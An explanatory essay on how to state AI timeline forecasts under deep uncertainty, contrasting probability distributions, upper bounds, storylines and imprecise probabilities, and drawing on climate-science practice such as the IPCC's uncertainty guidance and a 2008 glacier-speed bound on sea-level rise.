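# Upper bounds and scenario storylines in AI timeline forecasts under deep uncertainty

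## Timeline forecasts, bounds, storylines and deep uncertainty

An AI timeline forecast predicts when artificial intelligence will reach a defined level of capability or effect. Forecasters usually give it as a probability distribution over future years, or as a single year picked from such a distribution. People want these forecasts for planning. For example, a government has to judge how soon it needs a law, and a doctoral student whether a thesis on AI safety will come in time to matter. A forecaster who cannot justify a full distribution can instead state a bound, which is a limit the forecaster claims events will not cross. The forecaster can also write a storyline, which is a self-consistent account of how events could unfold from stated assumptions, with no probability attached.

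### Milestones and automated AI research

A timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach some milestone, which can be a level or an event, and people who argue about "timelines" often have different milestones in mind. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, published in the newsletter thezvi, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz listed several: an AI system with some particular capability, an effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and human extinction. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord uses the point at which AI changes civilisation, for instance by making half of all people permanently unemployable or by doubling the global rate of technological progress. He chose it because most plans need to produce results before then.

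The choice can move the date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the RAND Corporation, cites a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for full automation of labour. Full automation requires businesses to deploy the machines as well as engineers to build them, but 69 years is a long time for deployment. Reframing the question about a single milestone shifted answers by ten to fifteen years.

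Exact wording does not solve the problem. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, criticizes the forecasting site Metaculus's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) as both too strict and too loose. The definition includes robotics, so an AI that can do remote office jobs could still fail to meet it. It also leaves out long projects and new scientific insight, so an AI could meet it without being able to do most remote office jobs.

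Automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work that improves AI systems, matters more than most milestones because reaching it could speed up further progress and bring the others closer. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, marks this milestone with its "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the stage at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The most direct outside evidence on how far companies have come is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to internal data at the AI company Anthropic for the assessment. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) relays METR's main estimates, which are that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, that anything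 from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration comes from AI. Outsiders cannot check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but added that "it’s hard to say exactly how much", in a reply carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Every later milestone depends on how strongly AI progress speeds up further progress. A growth equation can represent this effect, but its strength has to be estimated from evidence.

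### Reading a skewed distribution

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project publishes his full probability distributions, and one of them shows how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single year. It covers when an AI system will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ord reports that in early 2026 this distribution had its mode in 2028, its median in 2030 and an 80% interval from 2027 to some year after 2050.

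F(t) is the probability that the milestone arrives by year t. The mode is the single most likely year, where F climbs most steeply. Kokotajlo's mode was 2028, but his F(2028) was 0.27, so he thought there was a 73% chance that the milestone would not arrive by then. The median is the year in which F reaches 0.5. The 80% interval runs from the year in which F reaches 0.1 to the year in which it reaches 0.9, leaving a 10% chance on each side. This is a prediction interval, a range that contains the outcome with a stated probability.

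The bottom of Kokotajlo's interval is three years before his median, and the top is more than twenty years after it. Forecasts of AI dates tend to be lopsided in this way because the milestone cannot arrive in the past, but obstacles can delay it far into the future. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave three more examples in August. Its milestone was an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. All three forecasters put their 10% point in the first half of 2027. Their medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, and their 90% points were spread over forty years, falling in 2030, 2050 and 2070. Their agreement on the 10% point is weaker evidence than it seems, since the three work together and share a model.

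Ord objects to quoting one number from such a curve because listeners assume a narrow range around it. Someone who hears "4 years" will take it to mean between three and five. Ord also divides Kokotajlo's distribution by American presidential term, giving 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would ignore almost two-thirds of the probability, which is part of Ord's case for broad distributions.

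### Two upper bounds

People use "upper bound" for two different claims about AI. An upper bound on the date ("no later than 2030") limits how slow progress can be, while an upper bound on capability ("no more capable than this by 2030") limits how fast it can be.

An upper bound on the date of an AI milestone is different from an upper bound on AI progress. Let C(t) be the capability of the best AI system at time t, m the capability that a milestone requires, and T the date on which C first reaches m. Assume that capability never falls. Then an upper bound on the date, T ≤ 2030, is equivalent to a lower bound on progress, C(2030) ≥ m. An upper bound on progress, C(2030) ≤ c, gives a lower bound on the date, T > 2030, for every milestone with m > c. Such a milestone could still come in 2031, or never.

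In *Statement from Dario Amodei on the Paris AI Action Summit*, published in February 2025, Anthropic's chief executive expected AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030", a passage Ord quotes. This is a soft bound, because "almost" leaves an unstated chance of a later date, but it is still a far stronger claim than Kokotajlo's. If "almost certainly" means 95%, Amodei put F(2030) at 0.95. About a year later Kokotajlo, a leading figure among people who expect AI soon, put it near 0.5 for a similar milestone.

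An upper bound on AI's arrival date has to allow for anything that might delay AI, including a deliberate slowdown. Amodei's bound makes no exception for one, yet in September 2026 he called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, ETV Bharat reported. If companies did as he asked, his bound could fail even if he had judged the technology correctly. Mowshowitz makes his forecast conditional: if nobody acts to slow things down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028.

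Which bound a person wants depends on the mistake they fear. Suppose a security team at an AI company needs until the end of 2029 to protect its models against theft, and the danger becomes acute once AI can do the work of a research group unaided. The team wants a sound argument that AI will stay below that level through 2029, which is an upper bound on progress. A guarantee that AI will reach the level by 2035 wouldn't help them, because AI could still reach it in 2028. Now suppose a legislator's adviser doubts that progress will be slow and wants to persuade colleagues who think the subject can wait until the 2040s. She needs an upper bound on the date. If she told them that AI will not reach the level before 2030, they would agree and go on waiting.

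Bounds and prediction intervals also fail differently. A single outcome beyond a firm bound refutes it, whereas a good forecaster who publishes ten unrelated 80% intervals should expect to miss about two of them. The top of Kokotajlo's interval is not a bound on the date, because he gave a 10% chance to something later. Planners who want to be cautious without claiming certainty can use a high-end estimate, a deliberately cautious value near the top of what current evidence allows, without saying that events cannot exceed it. For example, a planner who used METR's range to assume that Anthropic's progress runs at three times its historical rate would be using a high-end estimate, because saying that a figure would not surprise METR is a weaker claim than saying that nothing could exceed it.

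### Storylines and scenarios

A storyline starts from fixed assumptions and describes, in order and in detail, what could follow from them. A widely known example is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others, in which an AI company uses its systems to build better systems and sets off a rapid acceleration. Readers have had trouble deciding what it claims. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that on the large questions (timelines, whether the AI shares human aims, government involvement) he and his coauthors wrote what they thought most likely, and he left open whether that meant the median or the mode for timelines. He agreed with his interviewer that many of the concrete details were improbable, as many details of any actual future will be.

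So the date in *AI 2027* is partly a forecast, but the plot is much less of one. According to Ord, 2027 was once Kokotajlo's median, but by the time of writing it was an early, illustrative date. Many media outlets still reported it as a precise prediction.

"Scenario" is the wider word, covering any account of a possible future, whether a story, a set of numerical assumptions or both, and with or without a probability. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003) propose that planners use computers to create hundreds to millions of scenarios, each combining a guess about how the world works with a choice of strategy. The planner looks for a strategy that performs tolerably across most of these scenarios, so they do not need to be read as stories.

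### Deep uncertainty

The same study defines the condition that makes such methods attractive. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the right model of the forces that will shape the future
- the probability distributions for the main variables in that model
- the value of the possible outcomes

A life insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk. It does not know which customers will die this year, but it can calculate its premiums from mortality tables that everyone accepts.

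Deep uncertainty is also different from imprecision. If everyone concerned accepted Kokotajlo's distribution and agreed on what they wanted, they would face a range of more than two decades but no deep uncertainty, because they could weight each year by its probability and choose the plan with the best average result. Conversely, if two camps each held a narrow range, one around 2028 and the other around 2060, a planner with no way to choose between them would be deeply uncertain. Lempert and colleagues warn that a policy tuned to a best guess, or to well-understood risks, may fail when surprises occur.

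AI timelines fit the definition best on its first two points. On models, Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that forecasters disagree strongly about how to extend the trend in METR's "time horizon", which measures the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete. Some expect it to grow faster than exponentially as computing power and algorithms improve, and the choice of trend can lead to vastly different dates. On probabilities, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says that its forecasters' overall views rest partly on their modelling and partly on intuition. Other informed people have different intuitions. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines.

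Some evidence points the other way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, AI experts mostly agree with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But this agreement is between the middle forecasts of the two groups. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) also reports the spread within the panel of 339 experts. Disagreement between forecasters made up 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each forecaster's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, a quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% and another quarter gave a chance below 30%.

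Values also matter, though they affect the decision more than the forecast date. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may still weigh security against innovation differently. Uncertainty is also deeper for some forecasts than for others. The same review finds that trends in computing power and investment have real predictive value, so a forecaster may have a decent probability distribution for next year's data centres but no defensible one for AGI.

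### How far definitions explain the gap

Two forecasts from 2026 give dates 23 years apart, but the two groups were answering different questions under different conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported 2050 as the expert panel's median date for AGI. In November, the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

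| Forecast | Milestone | Answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, April–May 2026 | AGI, once most panellists agree that it exists | Median 2050 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Kokotajlo, early 2026, from Forethought | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030 | None reported |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
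| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | As above |

The panel's AGI is much broader than a superhuman AI researcher. It has to be on sale and outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every primarily non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote in the same publication instead defines the milestone as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The AI Futures Project's closest match is "top-expert-dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. That milestone requires more skill than the panel's main definition, but lacks its explicit tests of price and availability.

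The forecasts still differ when their milestones are matched. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give a 35–65% chance that the milestone is reached before 2028. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts give a 25% chance by 2039 if AGI arrives this century, and an 80% chance that it does. Multiplying the two gives about 20% by 2039. This figure is rough because the institute took the medians of the two answers separately.

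The panel's median date is conditional on arrival before 2100, so it is earlier than the unconditional median. With an 80% chance of arrival before 2100, the unconditional probability reaches 0.5 when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. The conditional probability is 0.5 in 2050 and 0.75 in 2065, so a straight line between them puts the unconditional median at about 2057. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, while the panel's experts had to allow for one. Anyone who thinks a slowdown is likely would need to move the project's dates later before comparing them with the panel's.

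Timing explains a little more of the gap between the forecasts. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May, half a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the AI Futures Project's forecasters named as the largest single influence on their new dates. Comparing the panel's forecast with Kokotajlo's from early 2026 removes most of that difference in timing, because his also came before the assessment. His forecast used a milestone close to AGI, and its median was 2030, twenty years earlier than the panel's.

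Differences in milestones, conditions and timing therefore account for a few years of the gap, but the exact share can't be determined because the two groups never answered the same question. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that definitions drive some but not all of the disagreement across the field. The remaining twenty years or so of the gap reflect different beliefs about how AI progress works. An agency that averaged 2027 and 2050 would plan for 2038 or 2039, which neither group proposed.

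## Matching the form of a forecast to what is known

A forecast of AI dates should be no more precise than its evidence supports, so an agency choosing between two conflicting forecasts can first ask how much precision the evidence allows. Parker and Risbey call claiming more than that "false precision" in *False Precision, Surprise and Improved Uncertainty Assessment*, a paper on how climate scientists report what they don't know. In their example, an official will adopt a policy only if the probability of some event exceeds 0.65. An expert whose honest view is "0.6 to 0.8" reports 0.70, so the official adopts the policy. The official might have held back if the expert had reported the full range.

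A forecast can also be vaguer than the expert's beliefs. Parker and Risbey want a report of uncertainty to be faithful, meaning that it matches what the expert believes. An expert who thinks an event more likely than not, but tells the public only that it is possible, is being unfaithful. They also want the report to be complete, covering every significant source of uncertainty and all the relevant evidence. If a forecaster runs a model of AI progress with ten thousand different growth rates but never varies the model's equations, she will get a smooth, exact-looking distribution that omits her uncertainty about the equations, which may be her largest.

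### Six forms of forecast

In 2005 the climate researchers Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai ranked six forms of forecast from most to least precise. A forecaster starts with the most precise form and moves down the list until she reaches one she can justify.

The top rung of the ladder is a full probability distribution. To use it, the forecaster has to defend her 5th and 95th percentiles against the possibility that a process she left out could push them much further apart. She also has to explain why she rejected other shapes for the curve. The ladder's designers thought that estimates of the heating effect of greenhouse gases could meet these requirements.

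A forecaster who can defend the two percentiles but not the shape of the distribution should give only the percentiles. The designers called this form "bounds", but it is a 90% prediction interval, so if a forecaster's intervals always contain the true value, they are too wide. Parker and Risbey describe a check for ranges that are too narrow. The forecaster supposes that the true value came out 10% above the top of her range and tries to explain how that could have happened. If she can explain it easily, she needs a wider range.

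A forecaster who cannot defend an interval may still know the order of magnitude, which usually means the nearest power of ten. To check, she varies her assumptions within reason and sees whether the order of magnitude stays the same. For the date of an AI milestone, she can check whether the waiting time remains a matter of years, decades or centuries.

The next form is the expected sign or trend. The forecaster predicts, for instance, that a quantity will rise, without predicting by how much, and explains why a fall would be surprising. The arguments for a rise must be clearly better than those for a fall. In 2005, for example, scientists had good reasons to think that sulphate particles in the air cool the climate, even if they could not say how strongly.

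When plausible arguments point both ways, the sign of a change is ambiguous, so the forecaster sets out both sides and identifies the assumptions that would decide between them. The designers suggested this form for the Asian monsoon. Model projections of rainy-season rainfall in Southeast Asia ranged from a 5% fall to a 15% rise.

The lowest level is effective ignorance. A forecaster can know a great deal about a quantity and still understand so little about what changes it that every argument about its future is hard to believe. This differs from finding the quantity unpredictable, because a forecaster who understands the causes of change, and sees that their combined effect could raise or lower the quantity, can report an ambiguous sign and explain why.

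A forecaster who cannot estimate even the order of magnitude of the wait for an AI milestone is in effective ignorance about its date, because a date has no sign that she could forecast instead. She may still be able to forecast the direction of a change, such as whether progress will speed up.

### The IPCC's criteria

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, built a similar ladder into its rules. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out six criteria, citing the 2005 work for them, and uses two separate scales. Likelihood expresses a probability in words, with "likely" meaning at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Confidence is a rating from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree, and readers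 are not supposed to turn it into a probability.

| IPCC criterion | What the authors can determine | What they should report | Nearest rung |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | A probability distribution | The curve or its percentiles, with the tails where possible | Full distribution |
| E | The probability of an event or range | That probability | 90% interval |
| D | A range | A probability for the range if possible, otherwise confidence | 90% interval |
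| C | An order of magnitude | Confidence if possible, otherwise ratings of evidence and agreement | Order of magnitude |
| B | The sign but not the size | As for C | Expected sign |
| A | Neither, because the quantity is ambiguous or its causes are poorly known | Ratings of evidence and agreement, with the governing factors | Ambiguous sign |

Authors should use criteria E and F only when their confidence is high or very high, a condition that the ladder lacks. Parker and Risbey note that the other end of the IPCC's list has no option for effective ignorance. Authors can use criterion A for a poorly understood quantity, but it doesn't prompt them to write that almost nothing is known.

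Mastrandrea and colleagues prohibit the common practice of using "about as likely as not", which means a probability between 33% and 66%, to express a lack of knowledge. People give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because they know a lot about coins. A forecaster who has no idea may also say 50%, and her readers can't tell which reason she had.

IPCC authors have sometimes made their forecasts less precise when their models' results seemed overconfident. For the Fourth Assessment Report, they reviewed studies that gave 5–95% ranges for future global temperature under different emissions scenarios. They published ranges wider than many of these and still rated them only "likely". Parker and Risbey explain the change as an allowance for uncertainties that the formal studies had not covered well enough. They add that it was often unclear whether this allowance included unforeseen possibilities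 or only known gaps in the models.

The 2010 note seems to be the IPCC's latest. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both* (2020) observed that the IPCC had not updated it, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. The IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2025) describe how one working group recruited and trained authors for the Seventh Assessment Report, and mention no replacement. That is weak evidence, but a new note would now come late, because the IPCC (2026) scheduled the expert review of that group's first draft to end on 2 October. The IPCC's practice has changed more than its rules. *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC*, a 2024 history, finds that the panel has drawn increasingly on methods for deep uncertainty over twenty-five years, partly so that it could include findings that matter to policy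 but deserve less confidence.

### Imprecise probability

A forecaster may have good grounds for a range of probabilities but none for choosing one number within it. She might think, for example, that the chance of an AI milestone by the end of 2028 is between 5% and 30%. This range is an imprecise probability, which represents a set of distributions that she can't choose between. If she also gives ranges for later years, she can draw the set as two cumulative curves, as in this invented example.

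| Milestone reached by the end of | Lower curve | Upper curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 5% | 30% |
| 2030 | 12% | 50% |
| 2035 | 28% | 70% |
| 2045 | 50% | 85% |
| 2060 | 65% | 92% |

Any cumulative curve that never falls and stays between these two curves belongs to the set. The median could therefore come as early as 2030, when the upper curve reaches 50%, or as late as 2045, when the lower curve does. The chance that the milestone arrives in 2029 or 2030 could be as high as 45%, if the curve climbs from 5% to 50% over those two years. It could also be zero, if the curve reaches 30% in 2028 and then stays flat for two years.

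The range for 2028 can also be read as a pair of prices for a ticket that pays $100 if the milestone arrives by the end of that year. The forecaster would buy a ticket for up to $5 and sell one for $30 or more. At prices in between, she would rather not trade.

A planner can still make some decisions with a forecast this vague. If a safeguard is worth its cost whenever the chance by 2028 exceeds 3%, it is worth buying under every distribution in the set. If it is worth its cost only above 40%, it is worth buying under none of them. If the threshold is 15%, it is worth buying under some distributions but not others, and the planner needs some further reason to decide.

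New evidence can widen an imprecise probability, even when everyone agrees on how strong the evidence is. Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of reaching a milestone by 2028 at 5% to 30%, and a new result is four times as likely if the milestone is coming by then as it would be otherwise. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds by four, which raises 5% to 17% and 30% to 63%. The range grows from 25 percentage points to 46. A forecaster who chose an imprecise probability in the hope that data would soon narrow it could be disappointed.

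### The case for always giving a probability

Bayesians treat probability as a degree of belief, which a person can hold about an event that will happen only once. On this view a forecaster always has a probability to report, even if she dislikes it. For example, whether or not the planner buys the safeguard with the 15% threshold, she acts as though the chance were above or below 15%. If she refuses to name a figure, she still has to make that choice, and people who might have corrected her judgement can't see it.

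Withholding a probability also leaves readers to invent one. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider made this complaint in 2001, after the IPCC published a set of emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was. He wanted the experts to give probabilities so that policymakers would not have to guess them when judging the danger of warming. A reader who treats all the scenarios as equally likely is making such a guess, and the result depends on how many high-emissions and low-emissions scenarios the authors happened to write.

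Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, objects to how people use the term "deep uncertainty". Writers often trace it to the economist Frank Knight, but Cooke says that in Knight's work it meant subjective probability, which Knight hoped to quantify scientifically. He argues that people now often invoke it to rule out quantification, which makes it hard to carry uncertainty through a chain of reasoning. For example, the rough 20% chance of AGI by 2039 came from multiplying two answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. That calculation would have been impossible if they had answered either question with "limited evidence, low agreement".

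Toby Ord, writing for Forethought, accepts that AI timelines are deeply uncertain but still gives a full distribution. He forecasts the arrival of AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

Ord's main argument for such breadth is that experts still disagree. Someone with a narrow range has to believe that informed people whose estimates fall outside it are very unlikely to see things more clearly, although among equals that happens half the time. These people also come from different fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person can judge well. Ord adds that many of them have broad distributions too. In Epoch AI's summary of leading estimates from 2023, every 80% interval was at least fifty years wide. He thinks it would be reasonable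 to mix the distributions of three people who disagree, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil.

He also warns officials against treating uncertainty as permission to believe whichever date they like. He compares those who do to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because experts also consider that outcome credible. This is a good argument for giving probabilities, because it is harder for an official to ignore a 20% chance of disaster than to pick the convenient date from a list of credible ones.

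Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the emissions scenarios, answered Schneider in the same year. They argued that the probabilities used in natural science, which rest on repeated measurement, do not apply to social developments such as future emissions, and that researchers should study the whole range of outcomes instead of guessing which was most likely. The first argument will not persuade Bayesians, who use probabilities to express degrees of belief. Their position is more persuasive where the outcome depends on what readers of the forecast do. Governments influence how much carbon the world emits, and could influence when AI reaches a milestone. Forecasters can partly avoid this problem by making the probability conditional, as the AI Futures Project does when it assumes no deliberate slowdown.

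The IPCC still declines to back particular scenarios. Its chair, Jim Skea, said in 2026 that "there are no IPCC Scenarios", only published ones that it assesses, according to the Pacific news outlet PINA. He also said that clean energy and recent emissions had changed expectations, and that the next round of climate-model runs would cover a narrower range of emissions than the previous one. Narrowing the range seems hard to justify without a rough probability judgement that some of the old values had become too unlikely to include, though nobody has put a number on it.

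### What a very wide distribution adds

Ord imagines a policymaker summing up a distribution like Kokotajlo's as "no idea when it will happen". He thinks this undersells the distribution but is a pretty good summary of it, and of his own. If he is right, it is fair to ask what the full distribution adds to that summary.

Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he reckons takes about five years to go from the first plan to having a real effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so a book begun now has about an 80% chance of being in time. If he had published only his 80% interval, which runs from 3 years (the 10% point) to 100 years (the 90% point), the chance of arrival within five years could have been anything from 10% to 90%, and nobody could have said whether the book was a good idea. Adding his median of 12 years would have narrowed this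 range to between 10% and 50%. The 1 in 5 estimate comes from the shape he gave his probability distribution between 3 and 12 years.

Even a very wide distribution contains information that an interval lacks, but readers need to know whether its shape rests on evidence. This is most doubtful in the tail. Ord's 10% point is 3 years away and his median is 12, four times as far. The lognormal curve, a common choice for waiting times, is symmetrical in ratios, so one drawn through those two points would put the 90% point four times as far away as the median, at 48 years. It would also give a 21% chance of arrival within five years, which fits what Ord says. But Ord puts his 90% point at 100 years, which leaves 10% for anything later, while the lognormal leaves 2.5%.

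A forecaster could hardly tell the lognormal from the heavier-tailed curve by waiting, because they have the same median and nearly the same chance of transformative AI within five years. Twelve years without it would count against both about equally. Ord may well have good reasons for a heavier tail, but the extra weight is a judgement about how wrong today's thinking might be, and no data set determines its size. The person planning a book can ignore the difference, but it matters to someone who wants the average waiting time. That average is about 22 years on the lognormal. With a heavier tail, it depends on how the last 10% of the probability is spread over later centuries, and if transformative AI might never arrive, there is no finite average.

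Mixing the views of experts raises a similar problem, because somebody has to choose the weights. If one camp gives a 90% chance of some milestone by 2030 and another gives 5%, equal weights produce 47.5%. But if any weight from 20% to 80% on the first camp is defensible, the combined probability could be anywhere from 22% to 73%, which is again an imprecise probability. Ord's remark that the other person is right half the time applies to equals, and the camps may not regard each other as equals on this subject.

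Forecasts of AI dates have also moved a lot. Ord shows a chart by 80,000 Hours in which the average Metaculus forecast of the time until AGI fell from about fifty years to about five within a five-year window. He also reports that AI researchers' timelines shortened by about 30% between surveys in 2022 and 2023. These changes suggest that few people could have robustly defended their 5th and 95th percentiles, as the ladder's top two rungs require. They do not show that the earlier forecasts were unreasonable, since Bayesians should update on new evidence.

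Bayesians are right that a person who has to act ends up with something like a single number. A forecaster who has one should share it, but she can also share the range around it. A planner who hears "47%, but other reasonable weights give anything from 22% to 73%" learns the forecaster's best guess and how easily it could change. The best guess hardly matters for a plan that works at both ends of the range, but the planner should be wary of a plan that works only near the top.

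### Four AI quantities on the ladder

Training compute is the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. A full probability distribution for the industry's total training compute next year is defensible. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) describes long-run trends in computer hardware as impressively regular, which agrees with what Sarma and colleagues found. A forecast one year ahead also has a physical basis, because most of next year's large data centres must already be under construction.

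The largest single training run is harder to forecast because it depends on what one company decides. Parker and Risbey's check works well here. If next year's largest run turned out no bigger than this year's, that would be easy to explain, since a company might delay its biggest run for safety reasons or use its computers to serve customers. A forecaster should therefore give a 90% interval whose lower end allows for no growth, without specifying the shape of the distribution.

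A benchmark is a fixed set of problems used to compare AI systems. The best score on record can't go down, so a forecaster has to decide how much more than that she can claim about next year's best score. Chess offers an encouraging precedent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recount that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. They correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. But they had thirty years of data and a rating scale with no upper limit, while many AI benchmarks have a short history and scores that can't exceed 100%.

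How precisely a benchmark score can be forecast depends heavily on the current score. Suppose, for illustration, that next year's models multiply the odds of solving each problem by somewhere between 3 and 30. If today's best model scores 50%, next year's will score between 75% and 97%. If today's best scores 5%, next year's will score between 14% and 61%. A 90% interval is reasonable for a benchmark that models have partly solved and that has several years of comparable results. For a new benchmark with scores near zero, "higher than now" may be the most specific forecast anyone can defend.

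In August 2026, three forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated when coding would be automated. Their medians were 15 to 41 months away, so they agreed that the wait was a matter of years. Their 90th percentiles were about 4, 24 and 44 years away, so even these close colleagues did not agree on the order of magnitude of the upper percentile.

A pair of cumulative curves describes this better than any single interval. The three forecasters' probabilities of reaching the milestone by the end of 2030 ranged from somewhere above 50% to about 90% or more. The range of reasonable opinion is presumably wider, because people outside the project do not share its model. The figures were also soon out of date, since by November the same group expected an even more demanding milestone in 2027. The evidence supports little more than an order of magnitude for the central estimate and imprecise probabilities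 for particular years.

A forecaster can reasonably expect a company with automated researchers to make faster progress than it would without them, at least at first. METR's estimate of Anthropic's current speed-up points the same way, but it describes a company that still relies on human researchers, so it can't show what happens once they are no longer needed. The pace might rise a hundredfold if the feedback is strong, or perhaps threefold if it is weak. Because reasonable assumptions give such different answers, a forecaster can predict the direction of the effect but not its order of magnitude.

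It is ambiguous whether the pace would then keep rising. It might accelerate because better AI systems would be better at finding the next improvement, or slow down because the easiest improvements tend to be found first. Both arguments are plausible, so this isn't effective ignorance, but several of the conditions Parker and Risbey associate with surprises are present. They warn especially about systems that enter conditions unlike those in which they have been studied, because a feedback that once made little difference may become strong. A forecaster who draws a full distribution for this quantity has to assume how strong the feedback is, and that assumption will largely determine the distribution's shape.

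## How an upper bound is built

A forecaster can sometimes put an upper limit on how fast something will change without being able to predict its actual speed. She finds a quantity that constrains the outcome, establishes a limit on that quantity, converts the limit into the units of the outcome, and lists her premises. For example, if a bath holds 150 litres of water and its drain can carry at most 15 litres a minute, the bath will not be empty in five minutes. She can work this out without predicting when someone will pull the plug. This conclusion is valid only if the water has no other way out and the drain stays the same size.

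Setting an upper bound takes less knowledge than giving a probability distribution, because the forecaster doesn't need to know how likely the different outcomes below the bound are. She still has to understand at least one bottleneck well.

### The speed of glaciers

In 2008 climate scientists had no reliable model of how quickly ice sheets might slide into the sea. The IPCC had therefore left faster glacier flow out of its estimate that sea level would rise 0.18 to 0.6 metres by 2100. Other researchers, reasoning from models and ancient climates, thought a rise of several metres was possible. *Kinematic Constraints on Glacier Contributions to 21st-Century Sea-Level Rise* (Pfeffer, Harper and O'Neel, 2008) calculated how fast glaciers would have to move to produce a rise that large.

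Greenland can shed ice quickly only through glaciers that reach the sea and rest on beds below sea level. Each of these glaciers flows through a narrowest point between rock walls, called a gate. The gates with an open path to the ocean had a combined cross-section of 170 square kilometres.

To raise the sea by two metres on its own, Greenland would have to lose about 724,000 gigatonnes of ice by 2100. Surface losses would account for some 26,000 gigatonnes if they kept growing at their current rate. The rest would have to leave through the gates, at 8,341 cubic kilometres a year for 93 years. The gates have a total cross-sectional area of 170 square kilometres, so the ice would have to move through them at an average speed of 49 kilometres a year.

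At the time, the glaciers averaged 1.23 kilometres a year. They would have had to speed up fortyfold at once and stay that fast until 2100. A delay of twenty years would raise the required speed to about 62 kilometres a year, because the same ice would have less time to flow out. The fastest outlet glacier on record had reached 14.6 kilometres a year. Medvezhiy, a glacier that surges from time to time, once moved at 38 kilometres a year, but glaciers had held such speeds only for hours or days.

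One can easily vary the premises and check whether the conclusion still holds. The maps were coarse, so Pfeffer and colleagues repeated the calculation with every gate they had found, including those blocked by ridges of rock, and got a required speed of 29 kilometres a year. They also tried a tenfold increase in surface losses, although their table subtracts only about 72,000 gigatonnes, less than three times the original amount. Subtracting the full tenfold amount lowers the required speed to about 33 kilometres a year for the open gates and 19 for all gates, both still faster than the record for an outlet glacier.

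Pfeffer called this "a simple argument with no fancy physics" in Mongabay's *Sea level rise likely limited to 2-6 feet by 2100* (2008). The lack of physics is also its main weakness. Geometry sets the width of the gates, but the limit on speed comes only from observations made by 2008. Pfeffer and his coauthors acknowledge that they have "no physical proof" that glaciers cannot go faster for a century, but they argue that such speeds are so far outside experience that nobody should make them a central working hypothesis.

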